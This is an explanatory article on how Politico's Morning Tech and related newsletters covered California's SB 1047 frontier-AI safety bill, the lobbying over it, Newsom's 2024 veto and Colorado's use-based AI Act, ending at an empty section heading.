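# Politico's Morning Tech on California's SB 1047 and other state AI safety bills

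## What Morning Tech is and how Politico covered state AI bills

Morning Tech is the daily technology-policy newsletter of Politico, an American political news organisation. It is part of POLITICO Pro, Politico's paid service for people who work on policy. From 2024 on, Morning Tech and several other Politico titles covered a series of state bills on artificial intelligence. The best known is California's SB 1047, which addressed the safety of the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then, Colorado had enacted a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In 2025, lawmakers turned to the largest models again with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

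Most issues of Morning Tech go only to subscribers. Most of Politico's publicly available coverage of these bills comes from its other newsletters, and the titles are easy to confuse.

### Readers, writers and layout

Politico describes Pro as a subscription service for policy professionals and bundles the reporting with bill trackers, alerts and directories of officials. On its sales page, *California Policy, From the Inside Out*, Politico promises subscribers that they will shape the state's agenda as well as follow it. The newsletter's column of job moves gives an idea of who these professionals are. In one week of February 2024, it listed the AI company Cohere's first head of government affairs and a new policy director at BSA, a software trade group, hired to work on AI and state AI policy.

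Brendan Bordelon wrote Morning Tech for about a year from January 2022, according to a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism. He then moved to a new beat on the tech industry's political influence. Mallory Culhane became the main writer in February 2023 (Roush, *Culhane becomes Politico's Morning Tech writer*, 2023) and held the job for nearly the whole life of SB 1047. The day after the bill's final passage, Roush reported that she would join Bloomberg Law in September, when Newsom had to decide on the bill (*Bloomberg Law hires Culhane to cover litigation*, 2024). Politico named Katherine Long to anchor the newsletter in October 2025, though other reporters still wrote issues (Roush, *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*, 2025).

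Each issue goes out before 6 a.m. Washington time and follows a fixed order. *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (Culhane, 2024), the issue of 6 February, opened with a one-sentence summary of the day and a timed agenda of hearings and speeches. The lead item then previewed a House hearing, quoting remarks that the speakers had yet to deliver. Shorter items followed under headings for the White House, the Hill (Congress), the courts and K Street (lobbyists). The issue closed with one-line links, job moves and a second calendar. Exclusives carry the tag "First in MT". Many are letters that advocacy groups share slightly early in return for reaching the readers they want.

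### The issue of 7 February 2024

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. That day's Morning Tech led with state AI laws but did not mention his bill, because the issue went out at 5:49 a.m. in Washington, which was 2:49 a.m. in Sacramento. The issue is still useful because it shows how state AI regulation looked from Washington just before the bill was introduced.

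In the lead item of *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November*, Culhane (2024) counted 39 bills in 27 states on the use of AI in campaign messages. Legislators had proposed 21 such bills in the nearly two weeks since a robocall with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. The count covers only campaign messages, so it is far below the total number of state AI bills at that date. Later in the same issue, Amazon's general counsel speaks of hundreds.

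Both parties supported the campaign bills, and Indiana's House had passed one unanimously. But many of the bills only required a label on AI-made material, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Culhane that a label does nothing about the false content itself. He preferred Minnesota's 2023 law, which bans deepfakes made without the consent of the person shown and meant to sway a vote within 90 days of an election.

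The second item, under the K Street heading, has held up better. David Zapolsky, the Amazon counsel, had published a post that morning urging Congress to act on AI to "avoid a patchwork of state regulations". Culhane compared his plea to the industry's response in 2018, when California passed the first state privacy law. Companies rushed to Congress for a lighter federal law that would override it, but Congress never passed one. They learned to live with the state privacy laws that followed and in some cases to influence them. Culhane expected that they wouldn't be eager to repeat this with AI, and thought that lobbying for a federal bill might grow once states began to pass AI laws. She named California and Connecticut as the states to watch.

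In September 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon had already reported that tech lobbyists were pressing Congress while also fanning out to state capitals. Software lobbyists were helping to shape California's main AI bill of that year, and others were talking to legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois before any bill existed there. A month later, Korte and Gardiner, who covered Sacramento for Politico, found California lawmakers preparing new limits on AI after a few faltering attempts. By the time Amazon asked Congress to take the lead, tech lobbyists had been working in the states for months.

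### Preemption and patchwork

The terms "preemption" and "patchwork" both appear in that item and recur throughout the later coverage. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states by statute from legislating on a subject at all. A federal law may set a floor, meaning a minimum standard that states can exceed, or a ceiling that they can't. In the privacy fight, the industry wanted a ceiling with weak requirements. "Patchwork" is the industry's word for differing state laws that a company must obey at once.

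The patchwork complaint is stronger if state laws actually conflict. If one law is simply stricter than the rest, a company can follow it everywhere. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) similarly forecasts that companies will probably treat California's rules as a de facto national standard. That would address the inconsistency, but critics could still object that one state's legislature was writing rules for the whole country.

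Some state lawmakers concede part of the industry's case. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, has said that tech policy works best when it is consistent nationwide, and that this has been hard to get. The two sides disagree mostly about what should happen until there is a federal law, since preempting state laws without a replacement would leave no rules.

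Culhane's guess about lobbying held up. By November 2025 Morning Tech was telling readers to get an extra-large coffee to cope with the preemption news. Miller (2025), in *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil*, described a draft executive order that Bordelon and a colleague, Christine Mui, had obtained. Because a president cannot repeal a state law by order, the draft would instead set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, give the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a review of "onerous" ones, and withhold federal broadband money from states with strict rules. President Trump also wanted Congress to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Democrats were wary of overriding the states with no federal rules in place, and Miller quoted a person close to the talks who found it "hard to see this coming together".

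Three weeks later, Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura (2025) reported in *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* that the attempt to use the defence bill had failed and that Trump would sign an executive order instead. He signed it on 11 December.

### The sister titles, and the path of a California bill

Most of the publicly available newsletter reporting on SB 1047 ran in California Playbook, Politico's free morning newsletter on the state's politics. Politico launched it in 2015 as its first entry into California, according to a memo on Talking Biz News. *A brewing battle over AI* (Politico, 2024) named the bill in its lead item five days after Wiener introduced it, and included an interview with Wiener and the first objections from a tech trade group. On 21 June, *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Politico, 2024) exclusively reported a letter against the bill from the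 start-up investor Y Combinator. On 30 September, the morning after the veto, *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported Wiener's reaction and a new poll.

Those issues covered the bill at different stages in the legislature. A California bill starts in its author's house, the Senate for an "SB" and the Assembly for an "AB". Policy committees hear it first, then an appropriations committee reviews its cost, and the full house votes. The other house repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes it, and a two-thirds vote in both houses can override a veto.

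SB 1047 passed the Senate in May 2024 with little resistance, met opposition in Assembly committees in June, and reached Newsom at the end of August, leaving him until 30 September to act on it. *What You Need to Know About California AI Legislation* (He and Izaguirre, 2024), a POLITICO Pro analysis of more than 40 AI bills, noted that the appropriations committees had already stopped several that spring. It also named a Newsom veto as a possible obstacle, four months before he vetoed SB 1047.

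Unlike Morning Tech, Digital Future Daily is a newsletter of ideas about technology and power, usually built around one essay. Its issue on the veto of SB 1047, *What Gavin Newsom just did to the global AI debate* (Robertson, 2024), came out on 2 October and treated the veto as a setback for people worried about catastrophic AI risk.

In 2024, Politico described its POLITICO Tech podcast as a "daily download" on technology and politics; the podcast later became weekly. A September 2024 episode, with California reporter Jeremy White as guest, discussed whether Newsom would sign SB 1047. The following February, with new bills on the way, another episode covered how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz thought states should regulate AI.

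California Decoded, a POLITICO Pro newsletter on California technology policy, is the title most likely to mislead, because it now covers this subject but began only in early March 2025, more than five months after the SB 1047 veto. Politico's *Melania Trump finds Democratic friends* (2025), an evening edition of California Playbook, introduced it as "our new daily newsletter" and gave its space to a two-week preview that would end before 17 March. Politico's hiring fits that date. Roush (2025), in *Politico hires DiFeliciantonio to cover AI policy in California*, announced one of its reporters on 26 February, and Roush (2025), in *Politico names Anderson its California tech editor*, announced its editor on 10 March. Before then, Playbook covered the subject, and in December 2024 it was still leading with the new session's tech bills, in Politico's *Big Tech is back on menu* (2024).

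### Open copies and sponsors

Some complete issues of the paid newsletters are public, usually because someone who appears in one has posted it. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado posted the Morning Tech issues of 6 and 7 February 2024, which both have an item about him, on his official site. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, posted the issue of 20 November 2025, which mentions a letter it had signed. The California Decoded issue of 10 December 2025 is on the site of a state senator it quotes, and the children's advocacy group Children Now has posted a later one, Politico's *Is age gating social media the answer* (2026). Sometimes only an extract is public, as with Politico's *Answers, Pls* (2025), a Morning Tech item on Senator Elizabeth Warren's site about her letters to tech executives. The analysis by He and Izaguirre is in an author's online portfolio.

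This makes the sample lopsided. Politicians and campaign groups keep the issues that mention them, and few people in Washington had reason to keep one about a bill in Sacramento. So the scarcity of open Morning Tech issues on SB 1047 is not evidence that the newsletter neglected the bill.

The 2024 issues of California Playbook and the Digital Future Daily issue on the veto survive mainly as reposts on private blogs. Reposts are weaker evidence than copies on an official site, but other reporting supports their main points. For example, Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) confirms the Y Combinator letter, though it reports that more than 130 founders signed, while Playbook reported more than 140.

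Politico also sells space in these newsletters to organisations with business before government. The closing notice in Playbook's issue on the veto offered advertisers access to "our influential readers". Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, sponsored the Playbook issue of 6 May 2024, *A PAC that favors door knocks over TV ads* (Mason, Gardiner and Korte, 2024). That issue advertised a live Politico interview with Wiener on AI regulation.

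Two other sponsors had closer ties to the subject. Instagram sponsored the Digital Future Daily issue on the veto. Its owner, Meta, had written to lawmakers that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation in California", Local News Matters reported. The advertisement was for Instagram's new accounts for teenagers and did not mention AI. A project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association sponsored the Morning Tech issue on the draft executive order. He and Izaguirre had listed the association the year before among the main lobbies against California's AI bills. The project's advertisement attacked a bill on app stores, and the same issue gave an exclusive to more than 250 groups opposed to preemption. There is no evidence that either sponsor had a say in what the reporters wrote.

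## What SB 1047 required and who fought over it

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause mass deaths or very costly damage, publish a safety plan, and keep the means to shut the models down. Lawmakers amended the bill repeatedly between February and August 2024, so press accounts from different months describe different rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the version that both houses passed.

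### Which models the bill covered

The duties applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a newly trained model would be covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), Senator Scott Wiener's office described a system of that size as substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

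Both conditions had to hold. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. As computing gets cheaper, a developer could pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stay outside the law. A state agency would have reset the computation threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

A company also counted as the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost it more than $10 million.

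"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other comparably severe harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

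If a large laboratory spends $200 million on 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, SB 1047 covers that model, and the bill's first duties apply before training starts.

A start-up that spends $3 million fine-tuning an open model, one that anyone can download and modify, has no duties as a developer. If the open model is a covered model, its original developer must take reasonable care that modified copies don't pose an unreasonable risk. But the clause on fine-tuned copies mentions only those that cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it doesn't include the start-up's version. Both sides argued as if the original developer would be responsible for such copies, and a court might have agreed, since the bill was to be read liberally.

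A private university would have counted as a developer if it trained a model of this size. A public one probably would not have, because the bill defined a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. Few academics could have afforded to train such a model anyway. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, quoted Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's objection that a "kill switch" would further hamper students and researchers who already lack data and computing power. But the shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a copy on a university's own computers. The bill would have hurt researchers mainly if it had led companies to release fewer open models.

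### What developers had to do

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm that others might do by modifying the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

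Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, even inside the company, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, though *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024) described this as third-party testing of the models. A senior officer would also have to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

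The whistleblower rules applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. An employee could report any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules or the employer had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, cited these rules as one reason he supported the bill. CalMatters, whose story Local News Matters republished, noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google hardly mentioned the rules in their long letters against the bill.

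Liability depended on whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully it was followed, and how it compared with those of similar companies. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for a later violation. For the smallest covered model, those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave far lower maximums of $50,000 and $100,000, but in the final text those applied to auditors and the operators of large computing clusters.

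### From February to the August votes

According to CJR, a journalism magazine, Wiener conceived the bill after attending "salons" on the future of AI in San Francisco and wrote it with input from the Center for AI Safety, a think tank with ties to the effective altruism movement. The center's lobbying arm sponsored the bill with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California. In February, Wiener told California Playbook that he had spent months trying to head off opposition and would keep "an open door". The trade group Chamber of Progress immediately objected that the bill was unfair to newcomers because new models would need safety certification while models derived from existing ones would not.

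The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. In June, Y Combinator sent a letter defending "Little Tech", investors' name for small technology companies as a political interest. The founders who signed it feared liability for other people's misuse of their models. They also argued that they could go to jail, because the bill then required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener told POLITICO that this was "completely and utterly untrue". Perjury means lying under oath, so developers would not have committed it just by failing to foresee misuse, but the bill did contain a criminal penalty at the time.

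By August the dispute had reached Washington. In *Sacramento's AI fight goes national*, Korte and Gardiner (2024) led the 8 August California Playbook with a critical letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, whose district is in Silicon Valley. They also noted that every committee so far had passed the bill by a wide margin. Five days later Playbook PM, the newsletter's afternoon edition, added Representative Ro Khanna to the opponents. The same item reported a cost estimate in the billions of dollars for AB 2930, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on bias in automated decisions, not for SB 1047.

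On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that replaced the criminal penalty for false statements with a civil one and removed a planned state division to oversee developers. Lawmakers also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported that this power had been removed, but the final text still let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation and seek penalties over an imminent threat. The bill would still have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the thresholds and audit rules.

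Several of these changes responded to objections from Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. In July it had written that it couldn't support the bill without amendments. It wanted the new division removed and objected to lawsuits over negligence where no disaster had happened. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs". Anthropic thought it could comply, and it valued the public information about safety that the bill would produce and the pressure it would put on companies to invest in reducing risk. It still worried about broad enforcement and heavy reporting. Amodei also told Newsom that some framework of this kind was critical, whether or not it was SB 1047.

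The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. But Ghaffary gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gave it as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The counts probably differ because Assembly members can add or change votes later in the day if the result stays the same.

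### Start-ups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator argued that the bill would hurt small companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that it would hinder investment, weaken America's technological lead and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Wiener answered that the thresholds excluded start-ups, which was true of the bill's direct duties.

The better argument was that the bill would hurt start-ups indirectly. Many of them build on open models because they are cheap, and the bill would have given the companies that release those models new reasons for caution. Meta, which gives away its Llama models, told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage such releases. Google warned in its letter that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks,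 predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. But three of the top six already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise, so factors other than the bill were clearly contributing.

Mozilla president Mark Surman told Roll Call that a developer could do all the proper tests and still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*). He compared this to banning raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Mozilla (2024) had also written in August that responsibility should be shared in proportion to each party's role.

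In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that the bill did divide responsibility. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning took over the duty of care, and the original developer did not have to shut down copies outside its control. This answers the complaint about the kill switch, but only part of Surman's. A developer that released an open model was still responsible for foreseeing what others could do with cheap modifications, and it couldn't recall the model afterwards. Careful testing would have been a defence, since the standard was reasonable care. Even so, releasing a model openly carried more legal risk than keeping it on the company's own servers, which could have affected what companies chose to release.

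OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, Ghaffary reported. In California's quarterly lobbying reports, companies list the bills they lobbied on but give one spending total for all of them, so the reports don't show what a company spent on SB 1047. Pluribus News counted more than 150 organisations and individuals against the bill, and a Senate analysis found more than three opponents for every supporter.

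### Whether to wait for Congress

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote. In a letter quoted by LexisNexis, it called for "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". OpenAI also suggested that companies would leave California. Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever its headquarters were.

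Eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting deepfakes and misinformation. Khanna wanted lawmakers to start with clear labels on AI-generated material, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again after the amendments. They welcomed the new public reporting and supported the whistleblower rules and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal control of the physical tools needed to make the weapons. Such control would not address cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

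Gandhi replied that society shouldn't wait for perfect information, especially as many leading companies had already promised the White House they would do such testing. He also rejected the House members' claim that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. The bill asked developers only to "consider" such guidance. But the critics had a point about audits, because the first were due from January 2026, while the state had until January 2027 to write the rules for them.

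Lofgren and Eshoo said they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, but believed states should defer to Congress on this subject. Congress, however, had passed nothing comparable. Bauer-Kahan told Playbook PM, "It's cute that they're coming out against legislation and failing to do anything." Gandhi said Congress could override the state at any time by passing its own law, and the bill included a clause that gave way to federal law. The main drawback of California going first was that developers might have to adapt to its rules and then to different federal ones.

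### The supporters and their polls

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, supported the bill from the day of its introduction. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth" because progress had been much faster than he or anyone else expected. In August they wrote to state leaders with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that companies wouldn't need a licence or the government's permission to train a model.

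Wiener argued that the bill turned the companies' voluntary promises into obligations. He told lawmakers that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years, or what pressure for profit they would face. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, backed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision a "tough call". Wiener said that he and Musk had low opinions of each other.

Some of the bill's supporters were not convinced that machines would soon surpass people. The writer Gary Marcus, who doubts the industry's bolder claims, told Digital Future Daily in early September that even mediocre AI posed serious threats, chiefly through cheap misinformation. He had endorsed the bill as a way to hold companies accountable, though misinformation was not its main target. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who gave the bill qualified praise, thought superintelligence within 10 or 20 years was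 a serious possibility, but that policy should not treat it as certain.

The sponsors also claimed public support. Their main figure, 77% support among likely voters, came from a poll that David Binder Research conducted for the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi repeated the number to the House members without saying who had commissioned the poll. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, claimed even stronger support among tech workers without naming a pollster. An interested party can commission a sound poll, but few voters knew the details of the bill, so their answers could depend heavily on how the pollster described it.

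### Pelosi and the contest for her seat

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill the day after the appropriations vote. Pelosi (2024), in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", cited Lofgren's letter and referred readers to Li. Wiener hoped to succeed Pelosi in Congress, and many people in San Francisco politics expected her daughter Christine to run too. Politico linked Pelosi's statement to that possible contest. Pelosi told KQED that Politico's reporters "don't know what they're talking about" and that her position had nothing to do with elections.

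On 2 October, after Newsom's veto, California Playbook reported that some of Wiener's backers saw Nancy Pelosi's opposition to the bill as a proxy fight on behalf of her daughter, who might run for Pelosi's House seat (Politico, 2024). The item did not name the backers or offer direct evidence of Pelosi's motive. It also mentioned another possible influence, her long friendship with Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had lobbied hard against the bill. Pelosi's arguments also closely matched those of the House members who had written to Newsom the day before her statement, and none of them had a child who might run for the seat.

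Christine Pelosi announced in November 2025 that she would run for Wiener's state Senate seat rather than against him for Congress (SFist, *Christine Pelosi Will Not Run for Congress, Will Run for State Senate*, 2025). Nancy Pelosi endorsed another congressional candidate, Connie Chan, whom Wiener defeated in November 2026 (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Her endorsement of Chan is weak evidence about why she had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Playbook's October item had also discussed whether the tech industry's anger over the bill would hurt Wiener's prospects, and quoted a Meta manager who thought "the entire tech community" had turned against him, but it didn't cost him the election.

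## Newsom's veto, the Colorado AI Act and the choice between regulating models and uses

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline. He objected that the bill singled out models by size, regardless of what people used them for. Four months earlier, Colorado had enacted a law that regulates AI by use. It covers systems that help make important decisions about people, whatever the size of the model.

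### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill chose what to regulate.

Newsom first asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks". But SB 1047 used both. Developers had to test models above the thresholds, and the test results determined whether they could release them. Cost and computation are only a rough guide to where the danger starts, but developers can estimate them before training, when there is no model to test.

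Newsom then argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". A small model trained on data about viruses would be an example. If he was right, the bill was too narrow and should have covered dangerous small models as well, but the veto left models of every size without such rules. Covering small models would also have imposed duties on the start-ups that the thresholds were meant to spare. Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

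Newsom's third criticism was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) featured this passage in its announcement, and Politico quoted it in both its news story and the next morning's California Playbook. The passage is partly misleading, because the bill's safety duties fell on the developer of a model. A shop that used a large model to write product descriptions would have had none. Newsom had a point about a large model that only did harmless work, since its developer would still have had to meet the full requirements. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance what all its users will do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that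 once an unsafe system exists, nobody can enforce limits on its use.

Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He mentioned the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was preparing guidance on national security risks, and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Wiener called the suggestion that his bill lacked evidence "patently absurd", and told KQED that people were already trying to do the kinds of harm it addressed. Those attempts show that the threats were real, but not how much large models added to them in 2024, which was the disputed question. The bill would have helped to answer it by requiring developers to keep detailed records of their tests.

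Wiener also objected to the timing, telling Korte and Gardiner that he first heard these criticisms on the day of the veto. The same issue of Playbook had an exclusive poll of 1,685 likely voters by researchers at the University of Southern California and two other universities. About 57% supported the bill, 15% opposed it and the rest were undecided. Support was well below the 77% in the poll for the Center for AI Safety.

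### How Politico read the veto

Politico headlined its news story *Gavin Newsom vetoes sweeping AI safety bill, siding with Silicon Valley* (2024). This describes the result roughly correctly, though Elon Musk had backed the bill and Anthropic had cautiously favoured it. It also suggests a motive, which is harder to establish. The story's first sentence more precisely described Newsom as siding with "much of Silicon Valley and leading congressional Democrats". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) used a similar phrase, "Siding with Big Tech", as a subheading.

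Jeremy White and Lara Korte examined the motive in a Politico analysis, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Politico also published it under the headline "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill", according to the Center for AI Policy (2024), a campaign group quoted in the piece. White and Korte reported that the bill's opponents had hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom, and that Representative Zoe Lofgren had personally urged state lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote. They also quoted Newsom telling his friend Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness."

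The article's explanations of why Newsom acted are less certain. Catie Stewart, a consultant, thought a politician considering a run for president would be afraid to anger tech donors, but she used to work for Wiener. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor, pointed to California's reliance on income tax from the industry.

The economic explanation has the best support, because Newsom gave it himself in the conversation with Benioff. It also fits his other decisions, such as his vetoes that weekend of two union-backed bills on driverless vehicles. But in the previous month he had signed more than a dozen AI bills, including limits on election deepfakes and protection for performers' likenesses. Those bills dealt with particular uses or known risks, so his record also fits the reasons he gave in the veto message.

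*Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, presented the veto as a defeat of the people by "Silicon Valley's elite". It stated as fact that Newsom had given in to pressure and ignored his constituents, whereas White and Korte described the pressure and quoted other people's theories about its effect. The university poll does show that a majority of likely voters supported the bill, but more than a quarter had no opinion.

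In Digital Future Daily, Robertson focused more on what "safety" meant. He contrasted people who worried about catastrophes from future systems with those who cared more about present problems such as privacy, copyright and jobs. He thought the veto favoured the second group and, above all, the AI companies. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told him the defeat hurt because the bill "did so relatively little and yet still failed".

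Robertson associated the losing side with the view that AI development should pause until the worst outcomes could be ruled out, though SB 1047 didn't require a pause. He also expected California's next AI bill to cover a wider range of specialised uses. That was a reasonable inference from Newsom's message, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, again focused on the largest models.

### Colorado's law on uses

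The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applies to "high-risk" AI systems, regardless of how much computation or money it took to train them. A system is high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or is a substantial factor in one. Such decisions concern education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it helps make the decision and could change the result.

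The act addresses "algorithmic discrimination", which occurs when the use of an AI system leads to unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The discrimination does not have to be intentional. Both the developer of a high-risk system and the deployer, the company that uses it, must take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination.

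The developer must give deployers a summary of the training data, disclose the system's known limits and explain how it was tested for bias. It must also warn them and the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the system has probably discriminated. The deployer must run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. It must tell people before it uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, it must explain the main reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees can skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions, but must still notify people and hear appeals.

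A company that followed these rules would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and only the attorney general could enforce them. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the enforcement was very weak. By contrast, the Colorado Technology Association, an industry group, argued that rejected applicants could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse", since they wouldn't know whether a system had discriminated.

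As introduced, the bill also covered models. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to document their design and training data, and to mark AI-generated content so that software could detect it. Lawmakers removed these duties within a month.

### Connecticut's bill and the governor's doubts

Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate's majority leader, had worked with Connecticut senator James Maroney, whose bill was SB 2, on matching bills that other states or Congress could copy, according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Scherer traced the Colorado bill to model legislation by a human resources software company. One such company, Workday, said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It welcomed the Colorado law and hoped other states would take the same approach.

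Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto because he opposed regulating AI state by state, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*. The bill died on 7 May, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. Colorado's legislature passed its version the next day. The sponsors had wanted states to adopt the same rules, but Lamont's opposition left Colorado with rules that no other state shared.

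Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, had similar doubts, and his administration had asked Rodriguez to accept a task force instead. Polis signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations", warning of a "complex compliance regime" and asking lawmakers to improve it before the duties began in February 2026. The attorney general's office had testified that the bill had too few safeguards.

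Little of Politico's reporting on the Colorado law is freely available. The main item is *Two unlikely states tried to rein in AI*, a POLITICO Tech podcast episode with Morning Tech's Mallory Culhane, recorded while Polis was deciding whether to sign Colorado's bill. According to the episode description, the tech industry strongly resisted the Colorado and Connecticut bills, and Polis was under pressure to veto Colorado's. Culhane had told readers that February to watch Connecticut. Its bill failed, but much of the text became law in Colorado.

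### From delay to replacement

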